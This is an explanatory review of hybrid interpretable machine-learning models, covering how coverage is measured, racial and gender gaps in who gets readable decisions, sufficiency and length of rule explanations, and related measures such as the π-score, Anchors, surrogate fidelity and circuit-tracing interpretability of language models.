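On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Sets generally covered African-American defendants less often than the other racial groups, at all levels of overall coverage. Jabbar Zare and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest that such gaps may come from correlations between the features, the outcomes and group membership. A rule can produce a gap without mentioning race. For example, if a hybrid covers everyone aged 30 or over and nobody younger, and 70% of one racial group but 50% of another are in that age range, the two groups' coverage differs by 20 percentage points.

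Disparities were usually largest when total coverage was between 25% and 75%. Across four methods, three datasets and three attributes, ICD rose significantly from low to intermediate coverage and then fell or leveled off in 29 of 36 combinations. Relaxing the accuracy tolerance from 1% to 5%, which let in more models, raised the number to 34. These significance tests compare collections of models on a single test set per dataset, so they don't measure how much the pattern would vary with a new sample of people.

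Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. For two groups of equal size, ICD can't exceed 2C or 2(1 − C), whichever is smaller, where C is overall coverage. The gap can therefore reach 100 points at 50% coverage, but only 20 points at 10% or 90%. Gaps in the middle of the range can still be small, so their size is informative.

Individual arbitrariness (ICA) was also highest in the middle range for all four methods, and coverage similarly limits how high it can be. If the models in a range cover 10% of people on average, the average ICA can't be above 0.2.

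The width of the ranges also adds some disagreement. Models could all rank people in the same order, from easiest to hardest for the rules, and differ only in how far down the list they go. If their coverage were spread evenly between 25% and 50%, a quarter of the people would have scores above zero, averaging 0.5, because of the coverage levels the developers chose. Comparing models with almost identical coverage would separate this effect from real disagreement about who should get a readable decision.

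### A similar audit of credit scoring

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) looked for similar gaps in survey data from 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Its model predicts whether someone has a bank account, as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider for credit.

A readable linear model gives everyone a probability and a black box then adds a correction, so no gate assigns each case to one or the other. Kanziga and colleagues divide the linear model's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction, and classify a prediction as driven by the black box if the ratio is below 0.7. About 59% of test predictions fell into that class. The share was 18 percentage points higher for rural than for urban respondents, 32 points higher for people with at most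 primary education than for those with more schooling, and 22 points higher for Ugandans than for Kenyans. It was almost the same for men and women.

The formula may cause part of these gaps. If the correction is 0.05 for two people and the linear model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, their ratios are 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 and 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, so only the decision for the person with the low probability counts as driven by the black box. Education is the strongest single predictor in the data, so people with little schooling probably tend to get low probabilities.

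Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this link. They also acknowledge that the ratio changes if the model predicts the opposite outcome. If it predicted not having an account, the second person's probability would be 0.90 and the ratio would be 0.90/0.95 = 0.95, which counts as fully interpretable. A group could therefore move from the bottom of the audit to the top without any change in the decisions. ICD doesn't have this problem, because a gate sends each case to one part or the other regardless of how the outcome is labeled.

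### Capping the gap during training

Jabbar Zare and colleagues also built a remedy into HybridCORELS. The developer sets a maximum ICD, such as 0.05, alongside the minimum coverage. The search enforces this cap as it does the minimum coverage, by rejecting any list whose ICD in the training data is too high.

The search still explores longer versions of a rejected list, because another rule may close the gap. If a list covers 50% of men and 30% of women, adding a rule that matches another 20% of the women and no more men would make it acceptable. The shortcuts that let the algorithm skip hopeless lists remain valid, because a cap only removes lists and can't improve the scores of those that remain.

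How the search closes a gap depends on the minimum coverage. If the minimum is 60%, an 80–40 split between equally large groups has to become something close to 60–60. If it is 40%, the search could also reduce the better-covered group to 40%, which would equalize coverage without giving anyone an additional readable decision.

With a cap of 0.05, disparities on held-out data fell substantially on all three datasets and varied less between models. Individual models can still exceed the cap on new cases. COMPAS has about four men for every woman, so a test set of one fifth of its 7,214 records contains roughly 275 women. With so few women, sampling error alone can move the measured gender gap by about six points in either direction.

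Accuracy barely changed, falling slightly in some settings and rising slightly in others. On COMPAS, average accuracy stayed stable as the cap on the gender gap tightened from 1 to 0.01. The lists needed at most slightly more rules. This fits the earlier finding that many hybrids have nearly the same accuracy, since a search with so many good options can usually find one with a small gap.

The cap often reduced differences in the predictions as well. Statistical parity compares how often a model predicts reoffending in each group, while equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people who did reoffend. For the version of HybridCORELS that starts with a finished black box, tightening the cap on the gender gap from 0.25 to 0.05 had these average effects on COMPAS models in the highest coverage range:

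| Difference between men and women | Cap of 0.25 | Cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | about 25 points | about 18 points |
| Statistical parity | about 22 points | about 16 points |

The improvement was modest across all coverage levels, and in some settings there was little or none. This may be partly because some rules mostly predict one label, so a group they cover more often would also get that label more often.

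The cap had no clear effect on individual arbitrariness, which makes sense because it controls how many people in each group the rules cover, not which people. Two models could each cover 60% of men and 60% of women but overlap as little as possible. Both would have an ICD of zero, yet 80% of people would get a readable decision from only one of them. Jabbar Zare and colleagues consider arbitrariness harder to fix, because it is a property of a whole set of models and a training method can't measure it while building just one.

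### Whether coverage should be equal

The audit doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply yet, but related research bears on whether equal coverage is a good goal.

One argument for auditing who receives the interpretable decisions is that people whose cases go to the black box have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which can be worse for some groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested explanation methods that use a simple model to imitate a black box. Fidelity, or how closely the imitation matches the original, differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Retraining the simple models to treat groups more evenly reduced these gaps but didn't eliminate them.

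Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe how gaps in explanation quality between groups could cause harm. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. Doctors who see accurate explanations for men will notice the problem and use their own judgment, but if the explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, they may trust the model and misdiagnose more women. In the experiments, these gaps were more common when the black box was complex, which is also when developers are most likely to want a hybrid.

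Better training data may not solve this. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found gender gaps in the quality of explanations for five language models, even when they trained the models only on unbiased data. A group with low coverage in a hybrid system could therefore get fewer interpretable decisions and also worse explanations for the rest.

However, a covered decision may be less accurate. If a developer raises one group's coverage from 40% to 60%, and on the additional cases the rules are wrong 15% of the time and the black box 10%, the group's accuracy falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point. If the group is a tenth of the population, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. The stable overall accuracy in the audit is therefore compatible with a noticeable loss for a small group. Anyone who sets a cap should compare the accuracy of the rules and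 the black box within each group.

Rules can also use a sensitive attribute directly. The hybrids for ACS Employment in the earlier benchmarks predict that older women have no job. Such a rule raises women's coverage, which could reduce ICD, but it bases its predictions on their sex and age. People can at least see the rule and object to it, whereas a random forest could use the same attributes without anyone noticing.

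Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, show that simple models create a reason to use group membership even when it is irrelevant to the outcome. In their model, simplifying means putting different applicants into one category and giving them all its average score. For example, suppose a college stops reading essays. Among applicants with good grades, those with strong essays have a 90% chance of graduating and those with weak essays 50%, whatever their background. If 60% of the advantaged applicants but only 30% of the disadvantaged ones write strong essays, the average chances are 74% and 62%. Without the essays, the college can improve its predictions by marking down everyone from the disadvantaged group, including those who would have written strong essays.

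They also prove that for any simple scoring rule of this kind, some more complex rule admits better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group. A rule in a hybrid groups people in the same way, so covering more of a disadvantaged group could put more of its members into crude categories. But the theorem shows only that a better complex rule exists, and a black box trained on biased records may be very different from that rule.

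Another objection is that some groups have harder cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict students' answers and withhold about 20% of their predictions. The share was 15–18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for Years 9 to 11. The authors don't consider this unfair, because older students probably get harder questions. The same reasoning could justify unequal coverage in a hybrid, but it wouldn't show that the gap was unavoidable. A case may be hard for the rules only because the developer collected too little data on a group or left out the features that would make its members easy to predict.

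*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method that lets the designer set how often a model abstains for each group, while requiring equal rates of positive predictions across groups among people who receive a prediction. A hybrid's developer could similarly replace a single coverage target with separate minimums, setting a higher one for a group with a particular need for readable reasons. The abstention method assumes that someone handles the remaining cases accurately and fairly. In a hybrid, the black box handles those cases, so the developer would have to check its accuracy and fairness.

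A hybrid can be unfair even when it covers groups equally and both of its components are fair. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which a fair classifier and a fair expert produce an unfair system when deferral combines them. To see how this could happen in a hybrid, suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay a loan, and the rules and the black box would each approve 50 of them in each group. In the first group they would approve different people, so a gate can approve all 100 by sending each person to the component that would approve them. In the second they would approve the same 50, so no gate can approve more than 50. The gate can cover exactly half of each group, for an ICD of zero, and still approve twice as many creditworthy people in the first group as in the second.

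Groups with equal coverage may also differ in whether they can use the reasons they get. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them, and note that no existing metric measures it. If a lender's rules reject one group mainly for high debt and another mainly for age, both groups can read the reason, but only the people rejected for debt can act on it.

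## What a covered decision explains and what the number leaves out

Raising coverage, or distributing it fairly, is worthwhile only if covered decisions are actually explained. There is a good argument that hybrid models meet this condition, because the rule a person reads is the rule that made the decision. But every covered decision counts equally toward coverage, however long or arbitrary its rule is and however much depends on the outcome.

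### The rule as the decision itself

A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because if it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead of the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who reads a single explanation can't tell whether it is for one of those cases.

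A model can match another model's predictions and still be a wrong explanation of them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the output of the COMPAS tool, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in this data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a model because its explanation is misleading. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a black box that used race and gender. They were unwilling to trust it when they could see that it used these attributes, but misleading explanations led experts to trust the same model.

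Wang argues that hybrids avoid the problem on covered cases because the rule itself produces the prediction. The rule therefore describes the decision with "100% fidelity", and there are no competing explanations from different methods. The difference between such a rule and an approximation of the black box is easy to miss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes companion rules as surrogates that approximate a black box, whereas Pan and colleagues say their rules compete with the black box and locally replace it.

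The rule accurately explains the hybrid's decision, though, not the original black box's, and some of the decisions it makes explainable are ones the hybrid changed. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, 34 people got a different answer from the rules than they would have from the black box. They can see exactly why the hybrid decided as it did, but not why the black box would have decided otherwise.

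### Sufficient explanations

Suppose a lender refuses someone and gives a salary of $15,000 as the reason, while another applicant with a salary of $10,000 gets a loan. Frost and colleagues use a case like this to criticize Anchors, a post-hoc method whose rules hold only with high probability. An explanation is sufficient if everyone who fits it gets the same prediction, so this can't happen. Schwartz and colleagues similarly criticize methods that approximate a black box near one case. Users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far it extends, so they can't safely base decisions on it.

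A matching rule does not always fully explain a decision. Wang's heart disease hybrid has a negative rule for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4. Some of these patients also match a positive rule, which requires a cholesterol level of at least 234 and two other test results. They get a positive prediction because the system checks the positive rules first. The complete explanation of a negative prediction from this rule is therefore that the rule applies and neither of the two positive rules does.

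For a list of rules, Frost and colleagues include in the explanation every condition the system tested before it found a match. They classify most earlier hybrids, including Wang's, as lacking sufficiency, because a gate could send two people who fit the same rule to different parts of the system. This criticism is fair for hybrids whose gate is separate from their rules, and for Companion Rule Lists, where two users can choose differently for identical cases. It seems too strict for Wang's rule sets, whose explanations are sufficient once they include the failed positive rules.

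The order of the rules stops mattering if they all lead to the same outcome. A lender that only has to explain refusals could use a list in which every rule leads to a refusal. Any matching rule is then enough to explain the refusal, so the explanations are much shorter.

A sufficient reason for a refusal doesn't tell applicants how to get approved. If the reason is that someone uses more than 20% of their available credit, they will be refused until that changes. But getting below 20% may not be enough, because another rule or the black box can still refuse the application.

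### Two rules or two hundred

A decision counts as covered whether the interpretable component has two rules or two hundred, so Wang measured the number of rules separately, and training methods penalize size. Frost and colleagues' rule list for the bank dataset covers 99.1% of test cases with nine rules of one condition each, while their list for a credit-risk dataset covers a similar 98.4% but uses 28 rules of up to two conditions each. A complete explanation for someone who matches the last rule has nine conditions in the first list and up to 56 in the second. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

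In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people took more time over longer explanations and liked them less, but length had a much smaller effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that new concepts added about 20 seconds to response times, while greater length added about 10. The number of lines had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two domains tested. A short list of unfamiliar concepts could therefore take more effort to understand than a longer list of familiar ones.

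*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules more accurately and efficiently than if-then-else lists, where each rule depends on the ones before it. This is another reason to prefer lists in which every rule has the same outcome. However, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) mentions earlier work in which experts preferred longer rules. Counting rules is better than ignoring size, but it is only a rough guide to how well people understand the rules.

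### What a rule doesn't justify

Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and a rule does only the first. The second COMPAS rule adds to coverage by predicting a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, but it doesn't explain why the range starts at 24. The crowdfunding rule that predicted failure for every campaign launched before the 18th of the month is just as exact and sufficient, and it also adds to coverage, even though the pattern may be an accident of the data.

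The usual reply is that people can at least question a rule they can see. Rudin notes that the COMPAS tool ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. With a readable model, a judge would see the omission and could allow for it.

Readable rules also make clerical errors easier to avoid and find. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, about 73% of people have at least one error in their record. The three COMPAS rules use only age and prior crimes, so 2% of people would have an error in the inputs to their decision.

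These benefits depend on someone checking. Ferry and colleagues describe covered predictions as ones that people can understand and "possibly certify", but coverage is the same whether or not anyone has tried to do either.

### Easy cases and contested ones

The covered cases tend to be the easy ones. Heile and colleagues measured the difference for trees that can defer to a black box:

| Task | Error on covered cases | Error on deferred cases |
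|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Demand for rental bikes | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.6% | 36.2% |

The gap is small on COMPAS, where nearly every case is hard, but on the other three tasks the mistakes are concentrated among the unexplained decisions. The invented example is similar. The rules cover 60% of the cases, but 70 of the hybrid's 106 errors are on deferred cases, so two-thirds of the people who get a wrong decision receive no reason for it. They would benefit most from one, since it could help them show that the decision was a mistake.

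Wang defends replacing the black box on easy cases by arguing that it can also save money, because the rules use fewer features and a hospital might be able to skip expensive tests. That is a good reason to build a hybrid, but it doesn't show that 60% coverage meets 60% of the need for explanations.

### When no rule applies

The 22-year-old in the first COMPAS example can see why no rule applied. But two people who match no rule can get opposite predictions from the forest, so knowing that no rule applied is not enough to explain either prediction.

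Reading the black box instead is impractical. Heile and colleagues counted the yes-or-no checks that a boosted-tree model makes for one deferred case and found an average of about 1,000 on COMPAS and 5,500 on Adult Income. Retraining the model for deferred cases and simplifying it separately for each deferred region reduced these averages to about 800 and 4,000.

The main proposal is to defer in stages. A first tree decides the cases it can and passes the rest to a second tree, which does the same, and so on. A black box normally decides the cases left at the end, but a developer can use another small tree instead. Every decision is then readable, though this may reduce accuracy.

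Frost and colleagues accept that hybrids may be unsuitable where regulators require explanations for everyone. Consumer credit in the United States comes close to this. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as saying that every applicant refused credit has a right to a specific explanation, however complex the lender's algorithm. If a lender wanted readable rules to explain every refusal, its black box could never refuse anyone, so the lender could replace it with a default approval.

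### Two lenders with the same coverage

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, approve 700 and refuse 300. Each uses its own ordered list of rules to decide 600 of the applications. Within each list, every rule decides the same number of applications.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Rules | 3 | 40 |
| Approvals decided by rules | 400 | 600 |
| Refusals decided by rules | 200 | 0 |
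| Refused applicants with a complete reason | 67% | 0% |
| Average number of rules in a complete explanation | 2 | 20.5 |

Lender B explains only its approvals, and its explanations are long. Real hybrids can be just as one-sided. The single juvenile rule, for example, could only predict no delinquency. If the lenders reported coverage separately for approvals and refusals, along with the number of rules, anyone could see the difference between them.

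Covered and uncovered decisions can also involve different amounts of money. Suppose a third lender receives applications for 900 loans of $5,000 and 100 mortgages of $200,000, and its rules decide all of the small loans and none of the mortgages. Its coverage is 90%, but the covered applications account for only 18% of the money requested.

Developers could correct for this by giving important cases more weight. Heile and colleagues' training objective includes a weight for each case, which multiplies the penalties for errors and for deferring. They use the weights to focus later trees on difficult cases, but a lender could base them on the size of the loan. Choosing weights is harder when the stakes aren't financial. An unweighted count treats a small fine and a bail decision as equal, but to weight them, a court would have to decide how many small fines equal one bail decision.

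### Concepts from another model

In the bird-photograph hybrid, a neural network first estimates which named concepts are present, and a tree then uses them to identify the species. Schwartz and colleagues say the tree's path is a sufficient explanation "from the concepts", but the step from pixels to concepts can be as complicated as any other black box. The reported 57% coverage applies only to the step from concepts to species, and coverage would be zero if the explanation had to start from the pixels.

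Errors in the first step can add up. If paths have eight questions each and the network has an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly, about a third of the paths will contain at least one wrong answer.

Still, named concepts are useful because people can check them. Someone who looks at the photograph can see whether the bird has a grey back without knowing how the network decided, and models of this kind let users correct a concept and run the second step again. This works less well for concepts that people can't easily observe. A lender's rule, for example, might use a credit score that another company calculated with a secret model.

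### Whether the black box is needed

Rudin's most basic objection is that the black box may be unnecessary, in which case nobody has to go without an explanation. Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules using age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS tool.

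Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing these led to significant improvements. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. If they never do, a hybrid with 60% coverage leaves 40% of people without a reason for no benefit.

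Ferry and colleagues reply that hybrids turn the supposed trade-off into "something we measure and optimize". If accuracy stays level up to 100% coverage, Rudin is right about that dataset and the developer can remove the black box. If it falls, the developer can see how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose.

This is a good reply, but a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the black box is necessary. The result depends on which readable models and features the developer tried. In the spam benchmark, most of the loss disappeared once the trees could use exact values. A test on a fixed dataset also can't measure the benefit of improving the data after reading the model, as people did with the electrical grid.

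More recent results support parts of both positions. Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, write that a single well-optimized tree can match a black box mainly on noisy problems and that a gap remains elsewhere. The table compares a single tree, their staged hybrid with at least 75% coverage, and the boosted trees that the hybrid uses as its black box.

| Task | Single tree | Hybrid | Black box |
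|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.3% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Credit default | 82.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

On the first two tasks, the hybrid has no advantage, and the single tree explains every decision. On the other three, the hybrid recovers most of the accuracy that the tree loses. Rudin's objection was about high-stakes decisions, and here a readable model is enough for the court and credit tasks. Five datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer in either field should try a fully readable model before building a hybrid.

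### Explaining decisions while keeping the model secret

People also use "transparency" to mean disclosure, as when a company publishes its model. Coverage doesn't measure this. A lender could have full coverage because it uses readable rules for every decision, and still show those rules to nobody outside the company. Publishing every parameter of a neural network would leave its coverage at zero.

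Zhong and colleagues want lenders to give each refused applicant a faithful reason without revealing the whole model, which a competitor could otherwise copy by submitting many applications and collecting the answers. Under their definition, a faithful explanation must include every condition of a rule that the applicant matches, but it may also include other facts about the applicant.

Suppose the rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could tell a 19-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under". This explanation is sufficient, because everyone who fits it is refused, but it hides the fact that older people with the same income are refused too. The method adds conditions so that the explanation fits as few people as possible within a set length.

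Zhong and colleagues defend this by noting that the lender could have split the rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be a complete rule. But the applicant may reasonably conclude that age mattered, wait until turning 21, and be refused again. So an explanation can be faithful and sufficient but still be a poor guide to what the applicant should do.

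Wang calls a decision process transparent when people understand "wholly and precisely" how it produces a decision. A covered decision meets this definition for anyone who can see the rules. A company that advertises 90% transparency may lead the public to think they can see the rules too.

### What people will accept

Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people about how much accuracy they would give up for a readable prediction, and excluded ten who failed validation questions. Most respondents were students in computer science or business. Each person answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit or reoffending, choosing between a rule and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of both.

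About 80% of participants accepted the rule when its accuracy was up to 4% lower than the black box's in relative terms. If the black box is right 90% of the time, the rule would have to be right at least 86.4% of the time. When the loss was 5%, about another 20% of participants switched to the black box. At least 30% still preferred the rule when the loss was 25%.

The survey suggests that tolerance for lost accuracy is usually low but varies a lot between people. These losses apply to individual predictions, so the loss for a whole hybrid would be smaller. If rules covered 60% of cases and were 3.6 points less accurate on those cases, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.2 points. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a defendant whose case the tool decides may feel differently.

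Experiments on trust usually vary how interpretable the whole model is. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model that used two or eight features, and only some of them could see how it worked. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, on predicting the outcomes of speed dates. These varied how interpretable the model was and whether participants learned the real outcomes. Neither study tested a system that explains only some of its decisions.

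No study with human participants appears to have tested coverage directly. A researcher could give different groups equally accurate systems with 30%, 60% or 90% coverage, then measure how much people trust each system and how many of its mistakes they catch. It would be particularly useful to know whether sensible rules for easy cases lead people to trust the black box too much on the hard ones.

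## Other measures of how much of a system is explained

Several other published percentages describe how much of a system people can explain. They are easy to confuse with coverage but count different things, and all of them can be high even when a black box influences every decision.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases that the readable part decides | All cases |
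| Interpretable share (π-score) | Variation in the outcome that the readable part explains | Variation that the whole model explains |
| Reach of a post-hoc rule | Inputs that match the rule | All inputs |
| Precision of a post-hoc rule | Matching inputs that get the same prediction from the black box | Inputs that match the rule |
| Fidelity of an imitation | Inputs on which the imitation and the black box agree | Inputs tested |
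| Share of prompts explained | Prompts on which researchers felt they had learned how the model works | Prompts they tried |

### A readable share of every prediction

Hybrids divide the cases between a readable model and a black box. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, divide each prediction instead. Their model has the form

f(x) = π₀ + π₁(x₁) + … + π_d(x_d) + κ(x).

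Here π₀ is a constant and each of the other π terms is the contribution of a single feature. The term κ is a correction from boosted trees for effects that depend on several features at once. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts an income of $150,000. Having a PhD contributes $40,000, majoring in computer science $80,000 and working in California $20,000. The remaining $10,000 comes from κ, the black-box part, and nobody can assign it to a single feature.

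Each round of training adjusts the readable part while the correction stays fixed, then adds a small tree to the correction to reduce the remaining errors. A penalty discourages large corrections but does not cap their size.

Wang and colleagues use R² to measure how much the readable part contributes. R² is the share of the variation in the real outcome that a model's predictions account for. The π-score is the R² of the readable part alone divided by the R² of the whole model. The table shows four of their eight datasets.

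| Task | R² of the readable part | R² of the whole model | π-score | R² of XGBoost | R² of an additive model trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.893 | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.998 | 0.924 |
| Wine quality | 0.328 | 0.481 | 0.682 | 0.501 | 0.325 |
| Energy use | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.196 | 0.580 | 0.167 |
| Crime | 0.222 | 0.923 | 0.235 | 0.857 | 0.909 |

The whole model came within 0.03 of XGBoost on six of the eight datasets and beat it on the crime data. It did much worse than XGBoost on a dataset about blogs, with an R² of 0.51 against 0.63.

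The crime row shows a weakness of the π-score. The readable part explains only 22% of the variation there, but an additive model trained alone explains 91%, almost as much as the full system. The π-score therefore reflects how much joint training happened to assign to the readable part, which can differ greatly from how much a readable model could explain alone. The score was also unstable on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across five splits.

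Simplifying the readable part can also lower the score. When Wang and colleagues limited it to eight features, the error on the wine data stayed the same, but the π-score fell from 0.68 to 0.41 because the black box contributed more to the predictions.

The π-score describes a whole dataset. For a single prediction, the black box's share depends on the baseline the prediction is measured from. The $10,000 correction is 7% of the predicted income of $150,000, but if the average income is $60,000, it is 11% of the amount above average.

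Wang and colleagues also asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand. The students rated a model whose correction made up 10% of the prediction almost as easy as a linear model with the same number of terms, and easier than a linear model with 14 features. Ratings fell when the correction made up 40%, which some students called "vague and not as trustworthy". The journal version, *PIE*, cites research to argue that interpretability doesn't require exposing every detail, so part of the calculation can be left unexplained. That is a weaker standard than Wang's earlier definition of transparency, which required people to understand the whole decision process precisely.

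### The reach of a rule found afterwards

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a black box's prediction with a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Under one such rule, a model predicts no rearrest for people who have no prior convictions or prison violations and whose crime was not against property.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing the black box on random cases that match the rule. It looks for rules under which at least 95% of these cases get the same prediction. Of the rules it finds, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

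Ribeiro and colleagues call the share of inputs that match a rule its coverage. For boosted trees that predict reoffending, the average rule had a coverage of 4.8% and a precision of 94.8%. Such a rule would match about 48 out of 1,000 people, and the boosted trees would make a different prediction from the rule's for two or three of them. On a loan dataset, the average coverage was 28.4% and the average precision was 99.3%.

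These figures are for single rules. In one test, ten rules chosen for their combined coverage applied to about half of the cases. A hybrid with ten rules could also cover half of the cases, but in this test the black box still made every decision, so coverage in the hybrid sense was zero. A developer could build a hybrid by letting the ten rules decide the cases they match. If their precision is 95%, about 2.5% of all decisions would change.

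Predictions near the black box's dividing line need long, narrow rules. One man had a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the rule for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age range, occupation, race and marital status. A rule like this applies to very few other people.

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much of a model's behavior people could predict. They asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one rule made a prediction in 43% of cases and were right every time. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, a method that gives a weight to each feature, made a prediction in 89% of cases but were right 68% of the time. Predicting a higher share of cases can therefore reflect overconfidence rather than better understanding.

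### Agreement between an imitation and a black box

A surrogate is a model that imitates a black box. For yes-or-no predictions, its fidelity is usually the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. For numerical predictions, researchers often measure fidelity with R², using the black box's output in place of the real outcome. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the fidelity of a single rule can be measured by its precision.

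Like accuracy, fidelity can be high because one answer is very common. The review mentions that some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each class, which would show when this happens.

An imitation can also have high fidelity and still be hard to read. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write imitations of 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. The language model could only submit patient data and see the predictions. Its imitations had an average R² of 0.976 but a median of 128 terms. A standard statistical imitation with 42 terms reached 0.959. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree with identical predictions, but such a tree may be far too large to read.

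The result also depends on where the researcher tests the imitation. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted imitations around 50 points at which a neural network was almost undecided. The imitations were less accurate close to the points they were supposed to explain than over the whole surrounding area. The mean squared difference between the imitation's probabilities and the network's was 0.109 close to the point and 0.054 over the whole area, which correspond to typical differences of about 33 and 23 percentage points.

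Fidelity does not measure accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear model to imitate it. The imitation had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the real costs was 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87.

Two models can also agree for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one. It compared 11 models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for how strongly they favored one answer, but only 0.45 for how much removing a sentence changed that preference. Part of the 0.72 comes from both models getting the answer right, so it may overstate how similar they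 are.

The same rules can have high fidelity and no coverage. In the invented hybrid with 1,000 cases, the rules agree with the black box on 566 of the 600 cases they cover, a fidelity of 94.3%. If the black box made every decision and the rules served only as explanations, coverage would fall from 60% to zero, and the 34 people in the remaining covered cases would get an explanation for a prediction the black box didn't make.

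### Prompts that researchers could explain

Researchers try to work out how a large language model produced a particular answer after the fact, since these models have no gate that sends some prompts to an interpretable part. They sometimes report how often they succeed.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers train a replacement for part of the network, built from units called features that often match concepts people can name. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the next word. In a small test model, the replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

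This 50% measures fidelity. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the replacement match the original exactly. They then remove the less important parts of the graph. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behavior.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This share is the number of prompts on which the researchers were satisfied, divided by the number they chose to examine. They say the share is hard to quantify precisely, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

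The quarter is therefore a judgement about a method of analysis. Better tools could raise it without any change to the model, and researchers with stricter standards could report a lower figure from the same graphs. A hybrid's coverage, by contrast, depends on its gate and its mix of cases, not on who measures it. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when they studied poems, because they found signs that the model had planned a rhyme in only about half of them and couldn't tell whether it hadn't planned rhymes in the rest or their method had missed the planning.

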